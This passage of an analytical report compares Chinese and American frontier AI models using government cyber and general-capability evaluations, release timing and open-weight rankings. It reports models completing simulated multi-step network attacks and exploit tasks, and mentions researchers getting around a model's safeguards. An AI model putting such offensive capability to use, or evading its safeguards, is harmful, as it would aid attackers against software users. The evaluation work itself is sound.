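| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
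| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | PhD-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

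GPT-5 beat K2 Thinking on seven of the eight benchmarks. It led by half a point on MMLU-Pro, where even R1 was only 2.3 points behind, and by more than 33 points on Cybench. K2 Thinking was much closer to Opus 4 and beat it in science and mathematics.

CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That seems a little harsh, since K2 Thinking gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench and about 7 on each mathematics test. But it scored no higher on Cybench and gained just 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. A ranking that gives more weight to knowledge and mathematics could easily put K2 Thinking close to GPT-5.

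CAISI's scores are not directly comparable with the developers' own. R1 solved 25.4% of SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test but 49.2% in DeepSeek's. CAISI says its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and token limits.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek previewed the model. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas. The two held-out benchmarks were PortBench, which CAISI built, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private.

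| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
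| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

In mathematics, V4 Pro was almost as good as GPT-5.5 and beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests. It did far worse on the two held-out benchmarks and at hacking, where it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points.

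To calculate the overall ratings, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, the same logistic model that underlies the ECI. It fitted the model to individual tasks from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro:

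10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were therefore about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be from about 11 to 18.

The difference looks smaller in the benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI-2, scores of 46% and 79% correspond to odds of 0.85 and 3.8, a ratio of less than 5. One reason is that a benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models can do and some that neither can, which bring the averages closer together.

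CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. It also drew a trend line through each country's leading models, and the American line was about eight months ahead. The estimate of eight months comes from these comparisons, not from converting the 460 points into time.

### Why DeepSeek's own estimate was shorter

DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. But CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's published scores would make V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

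Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The table below averages CAISI's own scores for two groups of benchmarks.

| Group | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics (five benchmarks) | 91% | 89% | 94% |
| PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 41% | 56% | 76% |

DeepSeek's report on V4 included none of the three benchmarks in the second group. V4 Pro looks slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the first group alone, but it trails Opus by 15 points and GPT-5.5 by 35 on the second.

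Software engineering scores offer some evidence that DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro for public benchmarks. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 34 points behind on the non-public PortBench.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public and V4 Pro's gap was largest there. Scores on the science and mathematics tests are much closer to the maximum, which leaves less room for a gap. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond also require a model to work through many steps with tools, which is harder than answering a question.

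Eight months is the better estimate of how far V4 Pro trails in general ability, because CAISI tested more kinds of work and used some tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. DeepSeek's estimate may be more accurate for someone who mainly needs help with science or mathematics.

CAISI's result also depends on how it weighted the tests. It gave each of the five areas the same weight, so ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro's only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Cybersecurity made up another fifth of the total, and CAISI had to estimate V4 Pro's score there from a sample of the tasks. A different but equally reasonable weighting could have produced a shorter estimated lag.

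### Objections to CAISI's method

Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI has not published its tasks. CAISI promised a fuller description, but publishing the tasks would mean they were no longer held out. ARC-AGI-2 provides a partial check, since a private foundation wrote its puzzles and V4 Pro was about as far behind on them as on PortBench.

A tester could also try many benchmarks and report only those where a rival did badly. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out choosing tests because V4 Pro failed them, but CAISI still chose which areas to include and could have guessed where American models were strong.

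CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, where a wrong setting could also have lowered the model's scores. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. Reproducing that result makes a serious installation fault unlikely, but it is weaker evidence for the hacking and programming tests, in which the model also has to work with CAISI's tools.

Another reason for caution is that CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The center's duties now include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

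Lutnick's language was stronger than the scores justified, since V3.1 scored within 8 points of GPT-5 in science and on both knowledge tests. But CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro more cost-efficient than its American counterpart and later judged that a Chinese model was probably the best open-weight model in the world. The British results are also useful because UK AISI has less reason to defend American companies.

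The cost comparison is the weakest part of the evaluation. CAISI excluded every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small model with a rating of 749. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

This is a fair comparison for a customer choosing between those two models. But it leaves out the expensive American models that V4 Pro undercuts most, and even GPT-5, which CAISI considered V4 Pro's equal. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, about 45 times less.

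CAISI's 2025 evaluation has the same problem. It concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones because a single American model was 35% cheaper than V3.1 on average. The estimate of eight months does not depend on cost.

### GLM-5.2 and a lag of six months

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said that its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model less highly. It put the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, it put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a lag of four months.

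| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (held out) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Apart from hacking, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro, even though its lag was six months and V4 Pro's was eight. It gained 1 or 2 points on most of the other benchmarks and lost 2 on PortBench, all within the margin of error.

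CAISI had also changed its test suite, adding ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. V4 Pro might itself have looked less than eight months behind without ARC-AGI-2, so some of the apparent progress between April and June may come from the change in tests.

The software scores also weaken the suspicion that only Chinese models are trained for public benchmarks. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. American models' results can also differ widely between two programming tests, so a poor score on PortBench is not enough to show that a developer trained on the public test. GLM-5.2 was still 19 points behind Opus 4.8 on PortBench, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's claim.

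To get the best results from the Chinese model, CAISI used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without them. For the American models, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards, which can block requests about hacking. The tests therefore compared what the models can do, and ordinary customers may get less help with hacking from the American models than CAISI got in its tests.

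### UK AISI's measurements of hacking skills

UK AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity. The agreement makes CAISI's result more convincing because the two institutes used largely different tasks.

The British test had two parts. The first contained 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

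At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.5, released five months before it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens in each.

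| Model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the long attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for hacking even when new. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4 Pro lags on long attacks.

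The longer lag on the simulated network fits CAISI's results, in which Chinese models did worst on tasks with many steps. UK AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it did not know how to do the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

Other British estimates were similar. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag of open-weight models at four to eight months, using data from outside the institute. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, suggested a lag of five to seven months, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

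The shorter lag does not mean that Chinese models will soon match the best American ones at hacking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances UK AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump. The institute warned that its results could not be used to predict how long open-weight models would take to make the same jump. It also thought it might have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not tried to adapt its setup to each one.

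### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 scored between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models in the two institutes' joint test of hacking skills. The table gives the scores from UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Higher than K3 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the program (of 41 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

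K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten. If the average of 17 steps includes K3's successful attempt, its other nine averaged about 15.

The test was preliminary and covered only a few benchmarks. K3's overall cybersecurity rating was based on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than other models' ratings. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on its published benchmarks.

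Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found that K3 was much more reliable at hacking than GLM-5.2. On one set of long attacks, GLM-5.2 had often completed the first stages but never a whole challenge. K3 could keep track of an attack across several systems and recover from failed attempts. On a harder set named FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but had no verified successes, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

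These tests show a large gap in one field, cybersecurity, and CAISI did not publish an overall rating for K3. K3's weak first result on FrontierMath, a math benchmark whose questions are mostly secret, also suggests a lag of several months.

### GLM-5.3 and the Japanese test

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released its weights about two weeks later. The model used the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to further training, mainly reinforcement learning. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

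Government tests confirmed most of this improvement. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on 30 October. It gave each model one attempt at each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks and awarded up to 16 points per task.

| Model | Average score (of 16) | As a percentage | Tasks on which the model reached the highest level |
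|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 21% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 33% | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 52% | 8 |

CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points, or 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) explained.

GLM-5.3 had clearly overtaken Opus 4.8, an American model less than three months older. It may also have come close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3 and which scored 57% in CAISI's July tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) drew that conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They had expected other models to match Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks, and wrote that "those models have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and were arguing that Z.ai had released the model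 without adequate safeguards.

Results on the hardest tasks suggest that a gap remained. GLM-5.3 managed to run code of its own choosing on seven of the 41 tasks in the Japanese test. In July, the leading American models had done so on an average of 20. The test conditions were not identical, but the models could be equal only if those conditions accounted for this very large difference in results.

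ExploitBench is also public and uses known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3's training data may have included information about some of them. The Japanese institute warned that its results do not show whether the model can find new flaws, or whether its attacks would get past the other protections in a real browser.

In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

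The Japanese test also shows how much a wrong setting can distort a result. In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16, less than the 2.80 scored by its predecessor, GLM-5.2. It submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings, two of which controlled whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

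CAISI's check on GPQA Diamond would probably not have caught this problem, because answering a science question doesn't depend on what the model did 50 steps earlier. CAISI preserved the models' reasoning when it tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so it is unlikely to have made the same mistake. Even so, when a model scores very low on a long task, evaluators should check the records before treating the score as a measure of its ability.

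As of early December, GLM-5.3 was the latest Chinese model CAISI had assessed, and that assessment covered only cybersecurity. CAISI's most recent estimate of a Chinese model's overall lag was six months, for GLM-5.2.

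## Release dates and unreleased models

Almost every lag given so far is the time between two public releases. Release dates can mislead because China looks closest on the day one of its models comes out, and because developers may finish a model long before releasing it.

### Why a constant lag can look like catching up

Suppose both countries improve at the same steady rate, and every Chinese model matches the American model released seven months earlier. Each country releases a model every four months, with the Chinese release coming three months after the American one. In the table, the visible gap is how far the best released Chinese model is behind the best released American model, measured in months of American progress.

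| Month | New release | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | American | From month 8 | Equals the American model of month 0 | 8 months |
| 11 | Chinese | From month 8 | Equals the American model of month 4 | 4 months |
| 12 | American | From month 12 | Equals the American model of month 4 | 8 months |
| 15 | Chinese | From month 12 | Equals the American model of month 8 | 4 months |

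Neither country has changed pace, but a journalist who checked in months 10 and 11 would report that China had halved the gap, and one who checked in months 11 and 12 would report that America had doubled its lead. The visible gap is four months for a quarter of the time and eight months for the rest, so it averages seven.

Something similar happened with Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's September scores, the best Chinese model on 15 July 2026 was 8.9 ECI points behind Claude Fable 5. K3 came out the next day and cut the gap to 5.2 points. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, the gap shrank from 7.7 months of progress to 4.4. Zvi says that China generally looks one day further behind for each day without a release, then seems to catch up all at once.

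Comparing Chinese models' gaps to the frontier on their release days removes much of this effect. By that measure, K3 was about 3 points closer to the frontier than Qwen3.7-Max had been in May, but about 2 points further from it than R1 had been.

Release timing can also make China appear to be falling behind. After the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index reached 18 points in early December, 祁 (2026) asked in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* whether release cycles or a deeper change had widened the gap. Release cycles probably explain part of it, because the three American companies had just released stronger models while Z.ai and Moonshot had yet to release their next flagships. The revision of the index explains another part, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the older version. The gap on the day GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 comes out will be better evidence of whether China is falling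 behind.

### How long developers wait before release

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "unreleased models" for models available only, or almost only, to their developer. Outsiders find it especially hard to assess what these models can do.

Besides testing and safety, developers can have commercial reasons for keeping a model private. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private because they were uneconomical to offer and competitors might distill them. The companies would use those models to train cheaper ones for customers. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

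Companies rarely say when they finished a model, but they often say when testers first had access to it. The blogger miclchen collected these dates, with an AI model's help, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table combines some of them with GPT-4's internal use, from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and the date for Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are outside testing groups.

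| Model | Earliest access given | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI staff | March 2023 | 6 months |
| o1-mini | METR, 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | METR, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
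| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff, 24 February 2026 | None (announced 7 April 2026) | 6 weeks to announcement |

These intervals only approximate the time from completion to release. A company usually has a model before outside testers do, which would make the actual wait longer. But testers often receive an early version that the company keeps improving, which would make it shorter. For most recent models, it is reasonable to infer a wait of a few weeks, but a wait of many months would be a guess.

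The delays affect the lag only if they differ between the countries:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If companies in both countries wait three weeks to release a finished model, the lag between finished models is the same as the lag between releases. If American companies waited two months and Moonshot waited two weeks, K3's lag of about five months would become about six and a half. These delays are hypothetical, but scaling01 thinks more thorough American safety testing could add about a month.

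The US government also added delays in 2026. It temporarily placed export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards, and it initially told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, according to Fortune (2026). The White House also had a voluntary 30-day review for new models, but Zvi reports that Moonshot did not submit K3 to it.

There is little evidence about how long Chinese developers wait to release a finished model, apart from Zvi's view that DeepSeek rushed R1 out. K3's training data reportedly ran to early 2026, so Moonshot could have waited at most about six months after finishing the model. That limit is too loose to show whether Moonshot was quicker than OpenAI or Anthropic.

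Chinese companies may hold models back too. In early April 2026, developers had promised but not yet published the weights of several models, including MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6, according to AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026). However, Epoch AI dates the release of MiniMax-M2.7 to 18 March, so people could probably already use it through a hosted service. K3's weights also followed the hosted model, but by only 11 days. Such delays affect people who want to run a model privately, but they do not hide the model's abilities.

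A Chinese company could still have a much better model that nobody outside the company has seen. But Zhu Wenjia presumably knew about ByteDance's unreleased models when he said that it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement is some evidence against a large hidden lead at ByteDance, though not at other companies.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a yardstick

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of an American company withholding its strongest model. Anthropic put an early version through a 24-hour internal safety review before staff began using it widely on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

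The February date is probably too early, and using it would make the Chinese lag look longer. Epoch AI found that an early internal version was much weaker at cybersecurity than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The finished model may have existed for much less than six weeks before the announcement.

On 7 April, GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model on general release, was 7.7 ECI points ahead of GLM-5.1, the best Chinese model. The unreleased Mythos Preview was about 10 points ahead. At 14 points a year, leaving it out understates the American lead by roughly two months of progress. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, so this comparison uses scaling01's estimate of 161, which has a 90% interval from 158 to 166.

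That hidden lead in general ability did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later, with an ECI of 161.7. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Anthropic says Fable 5 blocks many tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 scored 162.5, so by the time K3 came out, the public could use American models with scores at least as high as the estimate for Mythos Preview.

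The lead was larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. Zvi considers Mythos unusual because it can combine many skills and carry out attacks by itself on a large scale, a difference that might not show up in a test of separate skills.

No Chinese model had reached 161 on the ECI by 1 September 2026, almost five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. K3 was the closest at 157.3. Its interval slightly overlaps Mythos Preview's, so a tie is possible but unlikely.

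Those scores do not cover the autumn models, and one of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have come closer. 祁 gives its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 47, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's on a recent version of the index. Sol's ECI is 161.1. If both index scores come from the same version, K3.1 Pro may have been near Mythos Preview's general level in October, about six months after the announcement. But K3 looked much closer to the American models on that index than on the ECI, so K3.1 Pro could match Sol on the index and still trail it on the ECI.

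Forecasters are also unsure of the date. The estimate from scaling01 is March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027. In April, its forecasters had on average expected an open model with Mythos-level abilities on 15 December 2026, but their range extended to May 2028. Sentinel's two questions differ because a Chinese model can reach 160 without having open weights or matching Mythos at hacking.

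GLM-5.3 may already have caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but the benchmark tests only one of the skills that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

### A mathematical result from an unreleased model

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. An internal model found it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

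A rotation of three-dimensional space maps its axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Hilbert spaces extend the geometry of ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The model constructed an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the five-page argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

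The proof shows that Anthropic had an unreleased model capable of original mathematics at a very high level. It does not show how much better that model was than Claude Fable 5.2, because a released model might have found the same counterexample with enough attempts. One solved problem is also not enough to estimate the gap in months.

No Chinese company appears to have announced a comparable result from an unreleased model. That is weak evidence of a lag, since a company might not have tried such problems or might have kept its results private. K3's weak first results on FrontierMath are better evidence that Chinese models trail in mathematics.

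### Does a model count if nobody can buy it?

An unreleased model hardly matters to customers. A business choosing a model in July 2026 could pay for K3 or Fable 5, but not for Mythos Preview. Axios argued that K3 could put pressure on American companies' prices and valuations, and on their case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, even if it was not the world's best model. An unreleased model does not win back customers who have already switched, even if it is six months ahead. Claims about competition for customers should therefore be based on comparisons of released models.

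Unreleased models matter a great deal for security. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to repair software while everyone else waited. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a good enough substitute. That substitute could be a foreign open-weight model, or a model obtained through theft or distillation. If attackers get one sooner than ordinary defenders do, withholding the original can leave defenders worse off relative to attackers, though it may still prevent some misuse. The relevant lag is the time until someone else has an equally capable tool, which may be shorter for one kind of attack than for general ability.

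An unreleased model could also help its developer build the next one. 祁 suspects that this process, called recursive self-improvement, may partly explain why American companies pulled ahead again in late 2026. However, Anthropic found in April that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, but attributed the gains to causes other than AI speeding up research. It also said it was less confident in its broader conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. If internal models start to speed up research substantially, the American lead could grow for months before it was visible in any released model.

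## The Chinese lead in open-weight models

China has led in open-weight models for most of the time since R1, and American companies are trying to catch up. This claim is much easier to defend than the claim that China has reached parity in frontier AI. One can test it by comparing the best models, counting downloads and derived models, or measuring how much people actually use the models.

### The most capable open-weight model

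An American company, Meta, led in open-weight models at first. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but DeepSeek's V3, released that December, was at least as good. During 2025 Alibaba's Qwen replaced Llama as developers' usual choice, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

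OpenAI released open-weight models again on 5 August 2025, with the gpt-oss family (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). According to Interconnects, gpt-oss was strong enough to suggest that the United States might have the smartest open models again in 2026. By July 2026 that looked unlikely. The best Western open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored 51 and 57.

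American companies published much better models that autumn. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open-weight model so far (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Amazon beat it with Ergo on 1 December, but Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. When K3.1 Pro launched in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, by 58 to 55 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The models it overtook included Chinese ones from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Franzen (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

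In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. He took the scores from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

| Model | Country | Weights published | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
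| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

By this measure, Llama 3.1 was closer to the closed models of its day than R1 or Kimi K3 was. Kimi K3's lag is shorter than on the ECI, where it was 4.4 months under a similar rule.

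On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while the open-weight models K3.1 Pro and Ergo had 337 and 323. Raschka estimates that Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro, because closed models had taken that long to get from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's. Ergo's weights came out 27 days after K3.1 Pro's, so an American company came fairly close to the Chinese leader within a month.

Amazon (2026) also compared Ergo with its rivals on 12 benchmarks, eight of which are in the table. Amazon wrote the first two in the table from its own business tasks and kept them out of Ergo's training data.

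| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Ergo | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon) | 58.6 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon) | 13.1 | 9.7 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
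| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 70.2 |
| FrontierML | 29.6 | 19.6 | 24.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 53.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 49.7 | 3.0 | 76.4 |

K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, and Ergo won all three of Amazon's own. Chinese models have tended to do worse on held-out tests, so Ergo might be better at programming. But Amazon presumably built Ergo for the kind of work in its own tests, which would help Ergo even on tasks it had never seen. Until someone other than Amazon runs a held-out test of both models, K3.1 Pro has the better claim to first place.

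The lead depends on one company. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, once counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models equalled or beat the best American one. By December 2026, on Amazon's figures, Z.ai was no longer among them, because its GLM-5.3 lost to Ergo on all eight benchmarks in the table.

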